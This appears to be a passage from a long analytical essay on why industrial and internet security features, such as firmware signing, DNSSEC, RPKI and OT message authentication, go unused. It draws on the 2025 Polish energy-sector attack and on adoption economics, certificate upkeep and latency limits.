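Factory passwords also let the attackers wipe controllers from the Polish supplier Mikronika and disable the devices that connect serial equipment to the network. The attackers logged in to local operator computers that still had the default administrator password from installation and ran software that destroyed files. They failed to guess the password on computers where somebody had changed it, and those computers survived.

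### The firmware check that nobody had switched on

Manufacturers can sign firmware files, just as a control room signs commands. Altering 240 bytes would have invalidated the signature, so a working signature check would have rejected the attackers' file even though they had a valid login.

Hitachi Energy introduced such a check, called secure update, in firmware version 13.2.1, but the owner has to switch it on. The Polish farms were running versions 12.6.6, 12.7.3, 13.1.1 and 13.5.2. Only 13.5.2 supported secure update, and CERT Polska found that it was not enabled on any of the devices that supported it. CERT Polska did not publish how many controllers ran each version, so the number that the feature might have protected is not publicly known.

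Secure update might have failed even if enabled. The flaw CVE-2024-2617 lets a logged-in user with sufficient permissions bypass it and install unsigned firmware. CISA's *Hitachi Energy RTU500 Series Product*, an advisory from January 2025, lists version 13.5.2 as affected. CERT Polska cited the flaw when describing the attack.

In March 2026, after CERT Polska's report, Hitachi Energy narrowed its description of the flaw in the US National Vulnerability Database. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-2617*, the bypass now applies only if the owner has not enabled secure update on all of the controller's CMUs, the modules that run its firmware. By that description, a farm running version 13.5.2 with secure update enabled on every module would have rejected the corrupted file. In 2025, the company had advised installing a newer version and also enabling secure update on every module.

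SecurityWeek's *Default ICS Credentials Exploited in Destructive Attack on Polish Energy Facilities* reported that Hitachi Energy attributed the compromise to "insufficient cyber-hygiene" around its devices, citing the default passwords, disabled security features and outdated firmware. Polish officials blamed Russia. Security companies and CERT Polska disagree about which hacking group was responsible.

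### A second power plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* raised the count of affected grid connection points to more than 30 and described another victim, a smaller heat-and-power plant that serves about 50,000 residents.

The attackers reached the plant through a wind farm. They used the farm's mobile router to enter a private mobile network that the grid operator uses to communicate with remote equipment. There they found one of the plant's controllers, whose administrator account still had the factory password. They spent a week exploring the plant's network from that controller, then connected to three Siemens controllers and, according to plant staff, put them into stop mode. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

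Staff first suspected a mistake by contractors working on site, and later restored the controllers from backups. Generation stopped briefly at this plant but continued at the wind and solar farms, and customers lost neither heat nor power.

The attackers had also set a password on the Siemens controllers to keep the plant's engineers from restarting them. If somebody at the plant had set a password first, the same feature could presumably have kept the attackers out.

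Secure versions of the grid protocols would not have protected the farms' controllers, because the attackers logged in through the controllers' own web pages and did not need to forge commands from the grid operator. At the second plant, the attackers did send commands over the industrial protocol S7, and a controller that required a certificate might have rejected them.

### Where each feature stopped

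Of the six steps from a published standard to a working check, these cases fall short at different ones.

| Finding | Step that failed |
|---|---|
| Modbus over serial cables has only a draft | Specified |
| No device offered Modbus Security in 2021 | Built in, bought or enabled |
| Polish controllers ran firmware older than 13.2.1 | Bought: the owners had not obtained a version with the check |
| Controllers on 13.5.2 had secure update off | Enabled |
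| Remote logins at the farms needed no second factor | Enabled |
| 548 OPC UA servers supported a recommended method but accepted weaker ones | Enforced |
| Secure update on only some modules lets unsigned firmware in | Enforced |
| Hundreds of OPC UA devices shared one certificate | Maintained |

The Modbus scan does not resolve three steps because a controller without the secure version looks the same from outside as one whose owner never turned that version on.

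Factory-default passwords are harder to classify. The Polish controllers required a login and rejected incorrect credentials, so a surveyor who checked only whether they required a password would have recorded them as protected.

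## The view that nobody gains by adopting first

Signing a controller's readings is useful only if the control room checks the signatures, so neither side gains anything by adopting the feature before the other. Economists call this a network effect, in which a feature becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. If the feature is worth almost nothing to the first adopters but still costs money to adopt, everybody may wait for everybody else, even though all of them would be better off adopting it together.

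### When waiting pays

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models this standoff. U is the set of all users, and A is the set of those who have adopted a feature. User i has a fixed cost of adopting, c_i, and a benefit, b_i(A), which depends on who else is in A and never falls as A grows. She adopts when b_i(A) exceeds c_i.

A feature spreads unaided only if users can adopt it in some order that leaves each of them better off as soon as they adopt. It has a "bootstrapping problem" when no such order exists, even though a group of users would gain if they all adopted it. Ozment and Schechter assume that users can see whether others have adopted, can adopt instantly and face no penalty for adopting late, so they lose nothing by waiting.

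To draw the curves, they let the benefit depend only on the fraction of users who have adopted, x, and make it the same for everyone. They take its shape from Odlyzko and Tilly, who argued that a growing network has diminishing returns:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

M is the benefit to each user once everyone has adopted. Suppose M is 3 and adopting costs 1, so that Q = e³ − 1, or about 19.1. If x is the fraction of users who have adopted, the benefit equals the cost when ln(1 + Qx) = 1, which gives x = (e − 1)/(e³ − 1), or about 0.09. For roughly the first 90 of 1,000 users, the cost exceeds the benefit when they join. Every later user gains by joining, so adoption sustains itself until all 1,000 have adopted and each has a net benefit of 2.

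### The extra cost of refusing unsigned messages

Authentication has a further difficulty, which Ozment and Schechter illustrate with email. Bob, who checks signatures, receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs everything she sends, but it may well be genuine if she has never adopted signing, and Bob usually can't tell which is the case.

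An early adopter of message signing can still accept unsigned messages, but then he gets no protection, like the pump controller that obeyed both authenticated and unauthenticated commands. If he refuses them, he loses contact with every honest person who does not sign, and that loss is greatest when few people sign.

Ozment and Schechter draw this cost as a curve without giving a formula. As an illustration, the formula 4(1 − x) makes the cost of refusing all non-adopters 4 when nobody has adopted and 0 when everyone has.

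| Share of users who have adopted | Benefit | Cost of adopting alone | Cost of adopting and refusing unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 1.91 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 60% | 2.52 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 2.66 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold rises from about 9% to about 61%. The exact figure depends on the 4, which is invented, but replacing it with 2 would still give a threshold of about 41%.

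Bob's difficulty disappears if he has a trustworthy way to find out who signs. He can then refuse an unsigned message from Alice, who signs, and accept one from Carol, who does not. SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers, does a version of this. The SSH program records which servers have authenticated themselves and checks that they do so again, which works because people mostly return to the same servers.

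### Ways past the threshold

Ozment and Schechter suggest several remedies, including mandates. A government or industry body can require everyone to adopt and fine those who refuse, or require only enough users to reach the tipping point. In the example, requiring 10% of users to adopt would be enough for an ordinary feature but nowhere near enough for signing with refusal. Credit card companies imposed a partial mandate when they required online merchants to use web encryption, but by 2006 most other websites had not followed. Mandates also force some people to adopt at a loss, and those people will resist unless somebody pays them.

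A subsidy lowers the cost. Halving the cost to 0.5 would cut the 9% threshold to about 3.4%. The US Department of Homeland Security was subsidising free software for DNSSEC, which signs internet names, on this reasoning. Suppliers can also bundle the feature with something useful from the first day.

Adoption can start inside one organisation that gets most of the benefit from its internal traffic. Companies, for example, first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. Separate organisations can get a similar effect by agreeing to adopt at the same time, though somebody has to recruit them, draft the agreement and enforce it.

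SSH is often cited as a success, but people disagree about which remedy it illustrates. Ozment and Schechter, citing a study by Rosasco and Larochelle, attribute its spread to low cost and to its use mostly within single organisations. Hallam-Baker (2007), in *Security Protocol Failures*, concluded from the same study that SSH succeeded because it could also carry graphical sessions from remote machines, an example of bundling. Both may be right, and neither explanation requires outsiders to adopt first.

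Hallam-Baker also offered S/MIME, a standard for signing and encrypting email, as a counterexample to the whole view. For years people had blamed its disuse on a shortage of programs that supported it, but Outlook, Thunderbird, Lotus Notes and AOL had all done so for almost a decade. He thought that users wanted something easy to deploy and use, and that S/MIME wasn't. A believer in network effects could answer that having a mail program with S/MIME built in doesn't make someone an adopter, since they still need a key and a reason to use it.

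### Signed internet names

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory computers use to look up the address behind a name such as example.com. An attacker who forges the reply can send the computer to their own server. With DNSSEC, the top of the directory signs the key of .com, .com signs the key of example.com, and example.com signs its own records. A computer that already has the top key can check the whole chain.

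DNSSEC lets a checker tell when a reply should be signed, because the parent domain's records show whether the domain below it signs. The checker can refuse unsigned replies for a signed domain such as example.com and still accept them for domains that have never signed. Adoption still has a network effect, because signing helps a domain's owner only if somebody checks, and checking helps users only if domains sign. Ozment and Schechter compared the two groups to video recorder owners and video rental shops.

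They expected partial mandates, bundling and subsidies to be enough for widespread adoption by those who would benefit, but didn't know how quickly it would come. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports in *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) that 36% of checks and 7% of signed links were in place in 2025, after about twenty years.

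The 36% is a share of internet users. APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) explains that its researchers test what proportion of users cannot reach a name with a deliberately invalid signature, so the figure measures enforcement. The 7% is the share of domains that have a signed link from their parent. A commentary on CircleID adds that internet providers mostly determine the 36% by choosing which lookup server their customers use, while domain owners determine the 7%.

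Jantzen and Thomassen (2025), in *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation*, estimate that 8% of domains are signed with DNSSEC, rising to 18% among the thousand most popular and 50–70% in some places. *Mind the Gap* (2025) counts 203,395 signed domains out of 3.9 million popular ones, or about 5%, though some denominators in the data are unresolved. Only 0.57% of queries are protected at both ends, up from 0.37% a year earlier, according to Cloudflare data cited in TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026).

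These numbers only partly support the view that nobody gains by adopting first. An owner who signs a domain today protects lookups by more than a third of the world's internet users without persuading anyone else to act, yet about 93% of domains have no working signature chain. Perhaps owners think forged lookups are too rare to bother with. If not, the obstacle must be the burden of signing.

Huque and Thomassen (2026), in *19th DNSSEC Provisioning Automation Panel*, say that tools now handle signing and key renewal within a domain. If one firm runs the domain's DNS records and another sold the name, however, the firm that holds the key has no direct way to send the key's details to the parent domain, so the owner has to transfer them by hand. Some registries, including those for .ch, .cz and .se, now collect the details automatically.

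Most of the registries that automate DNSSEC delegation updates are in Europe, in places where both signing and checking are already common. Automation may have raised signing there, or countries more interested in DNSSEC may have automated first. The .com registry, which holds 42% of all domains, cannot automate without approval from ICANN, the body that oversees the naming system. Sheng and Thomassen have since published the common rules that supporters hoped would bring that approval closer, in *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*.

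### Two ways to secure internet routes

The internet consists of more than 75,000 separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in check on these announcements. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) opens with a 2008 incident in which Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to some of YouTube's addresses. Routers prefer the route that covers the narrower range of addresses, so a false announcement like this one can be chosen over the real owner's.

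Engineers have produced two main protections, which have fared very differently. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Any other network can check an incoming announcement against the record and classify it as valid, invalid or without a record. It can then drop invalid routes and keep those without a record, without cutting off anyone who has not adopted RPKI.

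BGPsec authenticates the whole path of an announcement, not just its origin. Each network signs the announcement before passing it on, and its signature covers all the earlier ones. This protects against a forged path that ends at the right owner, which an origin check cannot detect. But it works only if every network along the path signs.

If an announcement passes through four networks, and each has adopted the protection independently with probability x, BGPsec covers the full path with probability x⁴. An origin check needs only the network that published the record and the one that checks it, so it works with probability x². At 50% adoption, BGPsec covers the path 6% of the time and the origin check works 25% of the time. At 80% adoption, the figures are 41% and 64%. Real adopters would probably cluster, which would help BGPsec somewhat.

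A participant on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for North American network operators, made the same contrast in 2023. An origin check still works after an announcement leaves a connected group of adopters, but BGPsec's protection does not.

Suchara, Avramopoulos and Rexford (2007) argued that a secure routing protocol must offer benefits early in its deployment to be viable. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP security in partial deployment*, studied a long period in which secure and insecure routing coexist. In slides for the IETF, they described BGPsec's gains over RPKI in that period as "meager" unless operators put security first when choosing routes. Operators normally weigh business relationships, and a router that prefers a cheap unsigned route to a costly signed one gets little benefit from the signatures.

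Uptake has matched these warnings. SIDN Labs' *BGPsec*, a 2025 evaluation by the research arm of the Dutch domain registry, found no production deployment of the protocol eight years after standardisation, and its researchers knew of no hardware router that supported it. They listed the lack of reward for early adopters among the causes, alongside the processing and memory that signatures require. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) attributes the low uptake to complexity. With so little use, it is hard to separate the effects of these causes.

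RPKI records have meanwhile spread quickly. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) found in February 2026 that 60.3% of IPv4 routes matched a published record, about six percentage points more than a year before. IPinfo's figure for October was 70% of routes, up from 54%. Coverage by address reached 65.0% on 28 September, and IPinfo's *RPKI by Country* (2026) shows China rising from 3.7% to 83.0% in one year.

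Enforcement is much rarer, however. In February, 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points were behind networks that drop invalid routes. The share was 61.3% in the North American registry's region and 13.2% in APNIC's own. APNIC reports that operators publish records first because doing so carries little risk and the tools are good, and that they put off enforcement because they fear dropping legitimate traffic.

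In DNSSEC, signing lags behind checking, even though a third of the world's users are ready to check domain owners' signatures. In routing, checking lags behind publishing, even though most of the world's routes are ready for network operators to check. If people were mainly waiting for the other side, both sides should be stuck at the start, or the lagging side should hurry to catch up once the other had moved. Neither has happened, and in both systems the group that lags is the one whose step takes more work or is more likely to break something.

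A network that checks routes is still exposed through neighbours that do not. Suppose network A drops a false route but its neighbour B accepts it. A sends traffic to B along what looks like the genuine route, and B passes it to the hijacker. A's own routing tables show nothing wrong, and *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) calls this kind of attack stealthy. It also cites an estimate that hijacks of a narrower address range would still succeed 40% of the time if 60% of networks enforced the check.

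Partial adoption nevertheless seems to help. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) cites figures from the security company Curator showing that the number of networks that hijacked routes fell by 38.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Curator credits RPKI, though it sells network protection and gives no control group. Its figures for route leaks, a fault that origin checks do not catch, offer a useful comparison, since the number of networks responsible for them fell by only 6.4%.

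Curator also described a hijack in which attackers announced part of the hosting company Hetzner's address space, and the false route passed the check because of how Hetzner's record had been set up. The attackers used the route to push a malicious update to some customers of a software firm that Hetzner hosted.

Indonesia is a clear example of coordination. Fewer than 1% of its routes had RPKI records in 2021 and more than 90% did in 2026, according to APNIC (2026). Workshops, emails and direct approaches to members helped, but a major push came when the national internet exchange, which connects nearly 800 networks, decided to drop invalid routes, changing the incentives for all of them. Enforcement by Indonesian networks themselves had reached only a little over 22%.

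The designers of ASPA (Autonomous System Provider Authorization), a newer path check, seem to have learned from BGPsec. A network publishes a signed list of the networks that carry its traffic, and others can use the list to judge whether a path is plausible. Routers along the path do not have to sign anything. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 556 networks with such records at the end of 2025, about 0.5% of networks, up from 87 a year earlier. The specification was still unfinished then. By May 2026 the European registry alone had more than 1,000 records, according to *Six Months of ASPA* (Bruijnzeels, 2026).

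### One owner at both ends

The internet's networks belong to thousands of organisations, none of which can give orders to the others, whereas a railway's radio network or a wind farm's controller has one owner. A company that owns every device can take x from 0 to 1 in a single decision. In the worked example, it would pay 1 per device and receive 3, skipping the loss-making stretch below 9%.

Ozment and Schechter's remedy of adoption inside one organisation implies that organisations that don't depend on outside adopters should adopt first. Yet Taiwan's high-speed railway apparently did not enforce TETRA's authentication challenge for its own handsets on its own base stations, and Polish wind farms left the firmware check off. Neither the railway nor the wind farms needed anyone else to adopt first, so a theory about waiting for others can't explain these cases as it stands.

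Defenders of this view can reply that a single owner may still have mixed equipment. A water company may have pumps, controllers and control-room software from half a dozen suppliers, installed over several decades. If twelve of its sixty controllers cannot sign their readings, the control room faces Bob's choice within the company, and refusing unsigned readings would leave it unable to monitor twelve pumps. CISA's finding that operators disable secure extensions to keep older devices working fits this account.

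Two products that list the same feature on their data sheets may still not work together. SIDN Labs tested all 15 pairings of its five BGPsec programs, including each program with itself, and three failed. In one of those failures, a message from the first router crashed the second. The programs were experimental and much less polished than commercial control equipment, but an engineer who has seen something similar happen in a live plant may well leave message signing turned off.

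Suppliers can also get stuck waiting for one another, since none gains much by building in a secure protocol that its rivals' devices don't support. The argument that nobody gains by adopting first applies fully where different companies' equipment has to work together, as on American freight trains.

For a single owner, though, the reply explains a short delay better than one of nineteen years. The owner chooses which devices to buy and, unlike Bob, can keep a list of those that sign. The control room can then refuse unsigned messages from the forty-eight controllers that can sign and accept them from the other twelve. An attacker could still impersonate one of the twelve, and the arrangement requires an accurate inventory and software that can apply a separate rule to each device. But most of the site would be protected, and the rest would follow as old controllers were replaced.

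Mixed equipment can't have made an identity check impossible for the railway in Taiwan, since the railway added one within five months of the false alarm. The Polish firmware check did not depend on any other device at the farm.

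## The view that running it costs operators too much

A company that owns both ends of a link can authenticate its commands without waiting for anyone else, but it has to pay for the equipment, put a key in every device, renew those keys for as long as the plant runs, and answer for any stoppage that authentication causes. Most of these costs begin after the purchase, so the catalogue price does not include them.

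The main evidence for this explanation is *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, an interview study that CISA published on 10 February 2026. Its title alludes to *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, a 1999 paper by Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar, in which most volunteers failed to sign and encrypt an email within 90 minutes using a program called PGP.

### What operators told CISA

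CISA worked with equipment makers and standards bodies, and asked owners and operators what motivates them to secure their communications and what gets in the way, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). The interviewees came from the water and wastewater, transportation, chemical, energy, and food and agriculture sectors. Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, described the project as a year of "customer-led research" in ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack*.

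Operators told CISA that they wanted authentication, particularly message signing, because it stops an attacker from impersonating a device or issuing commands. Their objections seem to have been mostly about what it would cost them and what it might break.

Upgrading a component to communicate securely can cost as much as the component originally did, and some suppliers also charge a licence fee. Operators also have to train staff, connect the plant to a system that manages certificates, and keep records for regulators. Many operators found the cost of segmenting and monitoring the network more predictable and easier to justify.

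A purchase can also cause problems years later. One owner in the study had to remove an entire architecture after the supplier of its proprietary system went out of business, according to GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA’s OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026).

Interviewees worried that uptime would suffer if they could no longer read their own traffic, if their networks took on more delay and load, or if the changeover disrupted a working plant. The first fear came largely from the belief that secure communication means encrypting everything. Engineers often diagnose a fault, such as a pump that keeps stopping, by recording and reading the messages on the line, which encryption would prevent. Signing leaves the messages readable, so operators who understood the difference would have one less reason to refuse.

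CISA's study is good evidence of the reasons operators give, but much weaker evidence of how much each reason matters. Interviewees can more easily tell a government agency that upgrades are expensive than admit that nobody at the plant had thought about the setting. The published accounts also give different proportions. Help Net Security reports that most interviewees found PKI difficult, whereas Goodman (2026), in *Securing Operations vs. Operators*, says that nearly every one cited it as a primary deterrent. Goodman was writing for BlackBerry, which sells help with certificates, and neither account gives the number of interviews.

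### Five hundred certificates

To renew a certificate, a device makes a new pair of keys and sends the public one to the certificate authority with a request. The authority checks that the request comes from that device, then issues a certificate, which a person or program installs. Every other device that talks to this one must already trust the authority. If a pumping station has no connection to the authority, a technician has to drive there.

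Most operators in CISA's study needed a service provider or system integrator to set up and maintain these features, and many expected to keep paying for that help. Responsibility is also unclear. Plant staff look after the field devices and a security team looks after the PKI, so neither may think it is responsible for replacing a pump controller's certificate before it expires.

Suppose the water company has 500 devices whose certificates last one year, and one renewal in 200 fails because someone forgot it or a device did not accept the new file. The expected number of lapses is

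500 × 1 × 0.005 = 2.5 a year.

If an operator has 500 renewals a year and each has a 99.5% chance of being done on time, the chance of a year without a lapse is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%. If each renewal takes a technician half an hour, all 500 take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

The company could buy certificates that last five years, which would cut the lapses to one every two years. A thief who stole a device's key could then use it for up to five years, unless somebody noticed the theft and set every other device to reject that certificate. Monthly certificates would limit the thief to a few weeks, but would produce 30 lapses a year at the same failure rate.

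Automating certificate renewal affects the number of lapses more than changing how long certificates last. If software renewed the company's 500 yearly certificates and failed one time in 2,000, the company would have one lapse every four years on average. But the devices would need a permanent connection to the certificate authority, which is often on the office network. GovWin IQ reports that CISA warned against making critical engineering processes rigidly dependent on office systems.

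The sum also treats each failure as separate, but many would not be. Devices installed in the same week have certificates that expire in the same week. If the authority's own certificate lapsed, devices could start rejecting all 500 at once.

A lapsed certificate does not always block a message. Protocols that run over TLS normally check certificates when a connection opens, so a connection that is already running may continue past the expiry date. The lapse would cause trouble when the controller next had to reconnect, perhaps after a power cut, which is a bad time to lose control of a pump. If one lapse in a hundred coincided with an urgent command, the company's 2.5 lapses a year would block one such command every 40 years. Nobody seems to have published the true rate. Operators in CISA's study said they feared dropped safety messages but gave no count of how often messages are dropped.

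Much of this fear concerns one rule, that the receiver must refuse an expired certificate. An expired certificate is still far better evidence of the sender's identity than none, because the sender must prove that it holds the device's private key. An outsider on the network cannot do this, and expiry does not expose the key. A pump controller could therefore raise an alarm and keep accepting the control room's old certificate for 60 days. This would help only attackers who had already stolen a key.

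Official advice is consistent with this view. *Secure by Demand* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) recommends products whose certificates "fail loudly" when they expire, without halting critical work. Operators have a harder decision when their equipment can only refuse expired certificates or ignore expiry dates altogether.

### Three milliseconds

Electrical substations have the tightest time limit. Protection relays monitor the lines for faults, and a relay that detects one sends a trip message that causes other relays to open their circuit breakers. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, allows at most 3 milliseconds end to end for certain protection messages. Operators told CISA that signing messages could exceed this limit on devices with slow processors.

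Within the 3 milliseconds, the sending relay has to prepare the message, the network has to carry it, and the receiving relay has to unpack it and hand it to the program that trips the breaker. Signing the message lengthens the first step, and checking the signature lengthens the last. If the relays and network already need 1.5 milliseconds, that leaves 1.5 milliseconds for signing and checking.

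How long they take depends mostly on the method. The table gives round estimates, not measurements from a relay, for well-written software on a small 32-bit processor running at 100 MHz, or 100 million steps a second. A chip with special circuits for cryptography would be much faster.

| Method | Time to sign | Time to check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA signature, 2,048-bit key | 300 ms | 10 ms | 310 ms |
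| Elliptic-curve signature, 256-bit key | 5 ms | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| Message authentication code (HMAC-SHA-256) | 0.2 ms | 0.2 ms | 0.4 ms |

The last row is calculated from the number of 64-byte blocks that HMAC-SHA-256 processes. A 200-byte message takes seven blocks once the key and padding are included. At roughly 3,000 processor cycles a block, that is about 21,000 cycles, or 0.21 milliseconds at 100 MHz.

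Both kinds of digital signature exceed the time limit, RSA by a factor of a hundred. The message authentication code stays well within it, raising the relays' total from 1.5 to 1.9 milliseconds. On an old 20 MHz processor, the same code would take about 1 millisecond at each end, bringing the total to 3.6 milliseconds, which is too slow.

The security standard for these messages, IEC 62351-6, has changed accordingly. Its first edition, in 2007, specified RSA signatures, which the 2020 edition replaced with message authentication codes.

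The faster method gives weaker proof of who sent a message. Trip messages go to several relays at once, so all the relays in a group share one key. A valid code shows only that some member of the group sent the message, so an attacker who takes over one relay can forge messages from the others. Someone also has to distribute and renew the group's key.

Sulwiński, in *There Is No Minimum OT Security Checklist*, argues that older relays cannot compute an authentication code within 3 milliseconds. That is plausible for 20 MHz hardware, though he gives no measurements. He also writes that TLS adds between 5 and 100 milliseconds to every packet. That range fits the start of a connection on a slow device, when TLS uses public keys, much better than it fits later packets, which carry only a fast code. Trip messages do not normally travel over TLS.

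Few industrial messages have a time limit this tight. The control room's "stop pump 3" command can take half a second without anyone noticing, so even the delay from the RSA signature would be tolerable. Latency is therefore a strong objection to authenticating trip messages between older relays, but a weak one for most traffic in a waterworks.

Slow communication links are a more common problem than slow processors. Suppose a control room polls 50 pumping stations in turn over a radio link or serial cable that carries 9,600 bits (about 960 bytes) a second. Each poll involves a request and a reply.

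| Proof attached to each message | Size | Added to each round of 50 stations |
|---|---|---|
| Message authentication code, shortened | 16 bytes | 1.7 seconds |
| Elliptic-curve signature | 64 bytes | 6.7 seconds |
| RSA signature | 256 bytes | 27 seconds |
| ML-DSA-44 signature | 2,420 bytes | 4 minutes 12 seconds |

ML-DSA-44 is the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's new signature methods, which should withstand quantum computers. According to GovWin IQ, CISA expects plants to move to such methods within the working life of equipment on sale today. Designers can avoid most of the extra load by using signatures only when a device joins the network and authentication codes for the messages that follow. Joining would still be slow, and an operator with hundreds of stations on old radio links might have to replace the links before making the move.

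CISA asks manufacturers to publish their own tests of speed and bandwidth. Without those results, an engineer who suspects that signing will be too slow has no easy way to find out, so leaving it off is the cautious choice.

### Agents who thought their radios were encrypted

*Why (Special Agent) Johnny (Still) Can't Encrypt*, a 2011 study by Sandy Clark, Matt Blaze and four colleagues, examines encryption in federal agents' radios, a security feature that the agencies had already paid for and wanted to use. The study concerns encryption, but authentication depends on the same work with keys.

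Federal surveillance teams used P25 radios, which can encrypt speech with a key that everybody in the group holds. Over two years, researchers set up receivers in several American metropolitan areas and recorded traffic on federal frequencies. Any speech they could understand was unencrypted. A significant fraction of the teams' supposedly encrypted tactical traffic was in fact unencrypted, including the names of informants.

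Some agents had left the encryption switch in the wrong position, and the radios gave them little warning. A handset set to encrypt still played unencrypted speech from a colleague, so the conversation sounded normal and nobody corrected the mistake. Sometimes a whole team was transmitting without encryption and didn't realise it.

The other common cause was that agencies changed keys often. An agent who had missed the latest change could not follow the conversation, so the team would switch to unencrypted speech to let the agent take part. The researchers recommended changing keys less often, since the changes were exposing more traffic than they protected.

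Key changes create the same upkeep problem as in the certificate calculation. If each of ten agents has an independent 2% chance of missing a key change, the chance that at least one lacks the key is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. When one agent lacks the key, the whole team communicates without encryption, because it needs to include every member more than it needs secrecy. The 2% is invented, but any group that must include everyone has the same problem.

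No one seems to have published a repeat of the interception study, so it is unclear whether federal agents do better now. In 2025, researchers found part of the same underlying fault in TETRA handsets, which accept unencrypted messages on encrypted networks.

### Features with little upkeep

Running costs don't seem to be the whole explanation, because operators also leave off features that cost little to run, such as the firmware check on the Polish wind farms' controllers. The manufacturer signs the firmware, so a farm should have few or no certificates of its own to renew. The check uses no bandwidth in normal operation and delays no commands. Owners of controllers on older firmware would have had to install a new version to use it, which may have required a site visit and downtime. But others had already installed version 13.5.2 and still had the check switched off.

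Taiwan's high-speed railway is a less clear case. To use TETRA's authentication challenge, it would have had to load a secret key into every handset, record each key centrally, and repeat both steps for every replacement radio. But the company added an identity check within five months of the false alarm, so it could evidently manage the work.

Fear of losing control may explain why some cheap features go unused. Sulwiński writes that many plants keep factory passwords deliberately. Managers worry that someone will need to log in to a controller at three in the morning while the only person who knows the new password is on holiday. Changing the password may also mean restarting the controller, which stops the process. Keeping the new password in a sealed envelope in the control room would prevent the lockout but not the restart.

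According to Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), standards bodies write protocols but leave operators to pay for them, make them work and deal with any failures. A plant engineer who enables a check will have to explain any stoppage it causes, but will get little credit if it prevents an attack. An engineer might therefore leave a feature off even if it cost almost nothing to run.

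### Signing first, refusing later

CISA responds to the cost argument by separating authentication into parts and adopting the easier ones first. According to GovWin IQ, it advises operators to start by signing messages without encrypting them or dropping any that fail the check, then tighten the rules as they gain confidence in the equipment.

Each half of this advice removes some objections and leaves others alone.

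| Objection | Signing without encrypting | Accepting failed messages at first |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers cannot read their own traffic | Removed | No change |
| A lapsed certificate blocks a command | No change | Removed for now |
| Signing delays urgent messages | Little change | Reduced if the device acts before it checks |
| Slow lines carry more data | Little change | No change |
| Somebody has to issue and renew keys | No change | No change |
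| New equipment and licences cost money | Little change | No change |

Leaving out encryption saves little bandwidth, because an encrypted message is usually about as long as the original and most of the extra bytes belong to the authentication code. It also saves little key management, because an operator who signs messages still needs a key in every device. The advice addresses the fear of disruption well but does much less about the cost of equipment and staff. Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure told Industrial News that many sites cannot safely retrofit cryptography and would need monitoring and other layers of protection until they next replace their equipment.

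During the first stage, the forged "stop pump 3" command still works. The company now gets an alarm, but only after the motor has stopped.

The alarm is also useful only if it is rare. If 500 devices each send a reading every ten seconds, the control room receives 4.32 million readings a day. A harmless fault, such as a drifting clock, that spoiled one signature in 10,000 would set off 432 alarms a day, and an alarm caused by a forged message would be easy to miss among them. The first stage is meant to find and fix these faults, which would have caused messages to be refused if the company had enforced the check from the first day.

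Signed messages also remain readable to anyone monitoring the line, which may help someone plan a later attack. CISA therefore advises operators to encrypt passwords and key exchanges from the start. Signing also does not stop an attacker who has taken over the control-room computer, because that computer will sign whatever commands the attacker types.

Operators are not required to move past the first stage. Internet providers have been much quicker to publish signed route records than to refuse false routes, because they fear dropping legitimate traffic. A water company could likewise pay for the equipment and certificates and then spend ten years only collecting alarms, during which an attacker's command would still stop the pump. A date for enforcement would help, as would a rule that each device moves to enforcement after three months without a false alarm, so that one faulty workstation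 does not hold back the other 499.

The company also does not have to treat all messages alike. CISA prioritizes protecting remote access, traffic between parts of the network, and uploads of firmware or control programs. Uploads are the easiest place to start rejecting messages that fail authentication. A controller that rejects a genuine firmware file keeps running the old version, and an engineer can fix the problem the next morning, whereas rejecting a genuine "stop" command may let a pump run dry or a tank overflow.

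## The view that suppliers and standards leave it optional

A Polish wind farm's controller had a firmware check that was off by default, so it gave no protection to an owner who left the settings alone. People who blame suppliers cite cases like this to argue that a feature will usually stay off if it is off on delivery, costs extra or works badly with another maker's equipment. They also argue that many operators never decide whether to use it.

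CISA and its partners wrote in *Secure by Demand* that the cost of industrial security falls disproportionately on operators, although manufacturers are best placed to improve the products. They also observed that attackers tend to target particular products rather than particular organisations, because a weakness in a product recurs wherever it is installed. A supplier can therefore protect thousands of sites by changing one factory setting, which operators would otherwise have to change at each site.

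### Who pays when a check is missing

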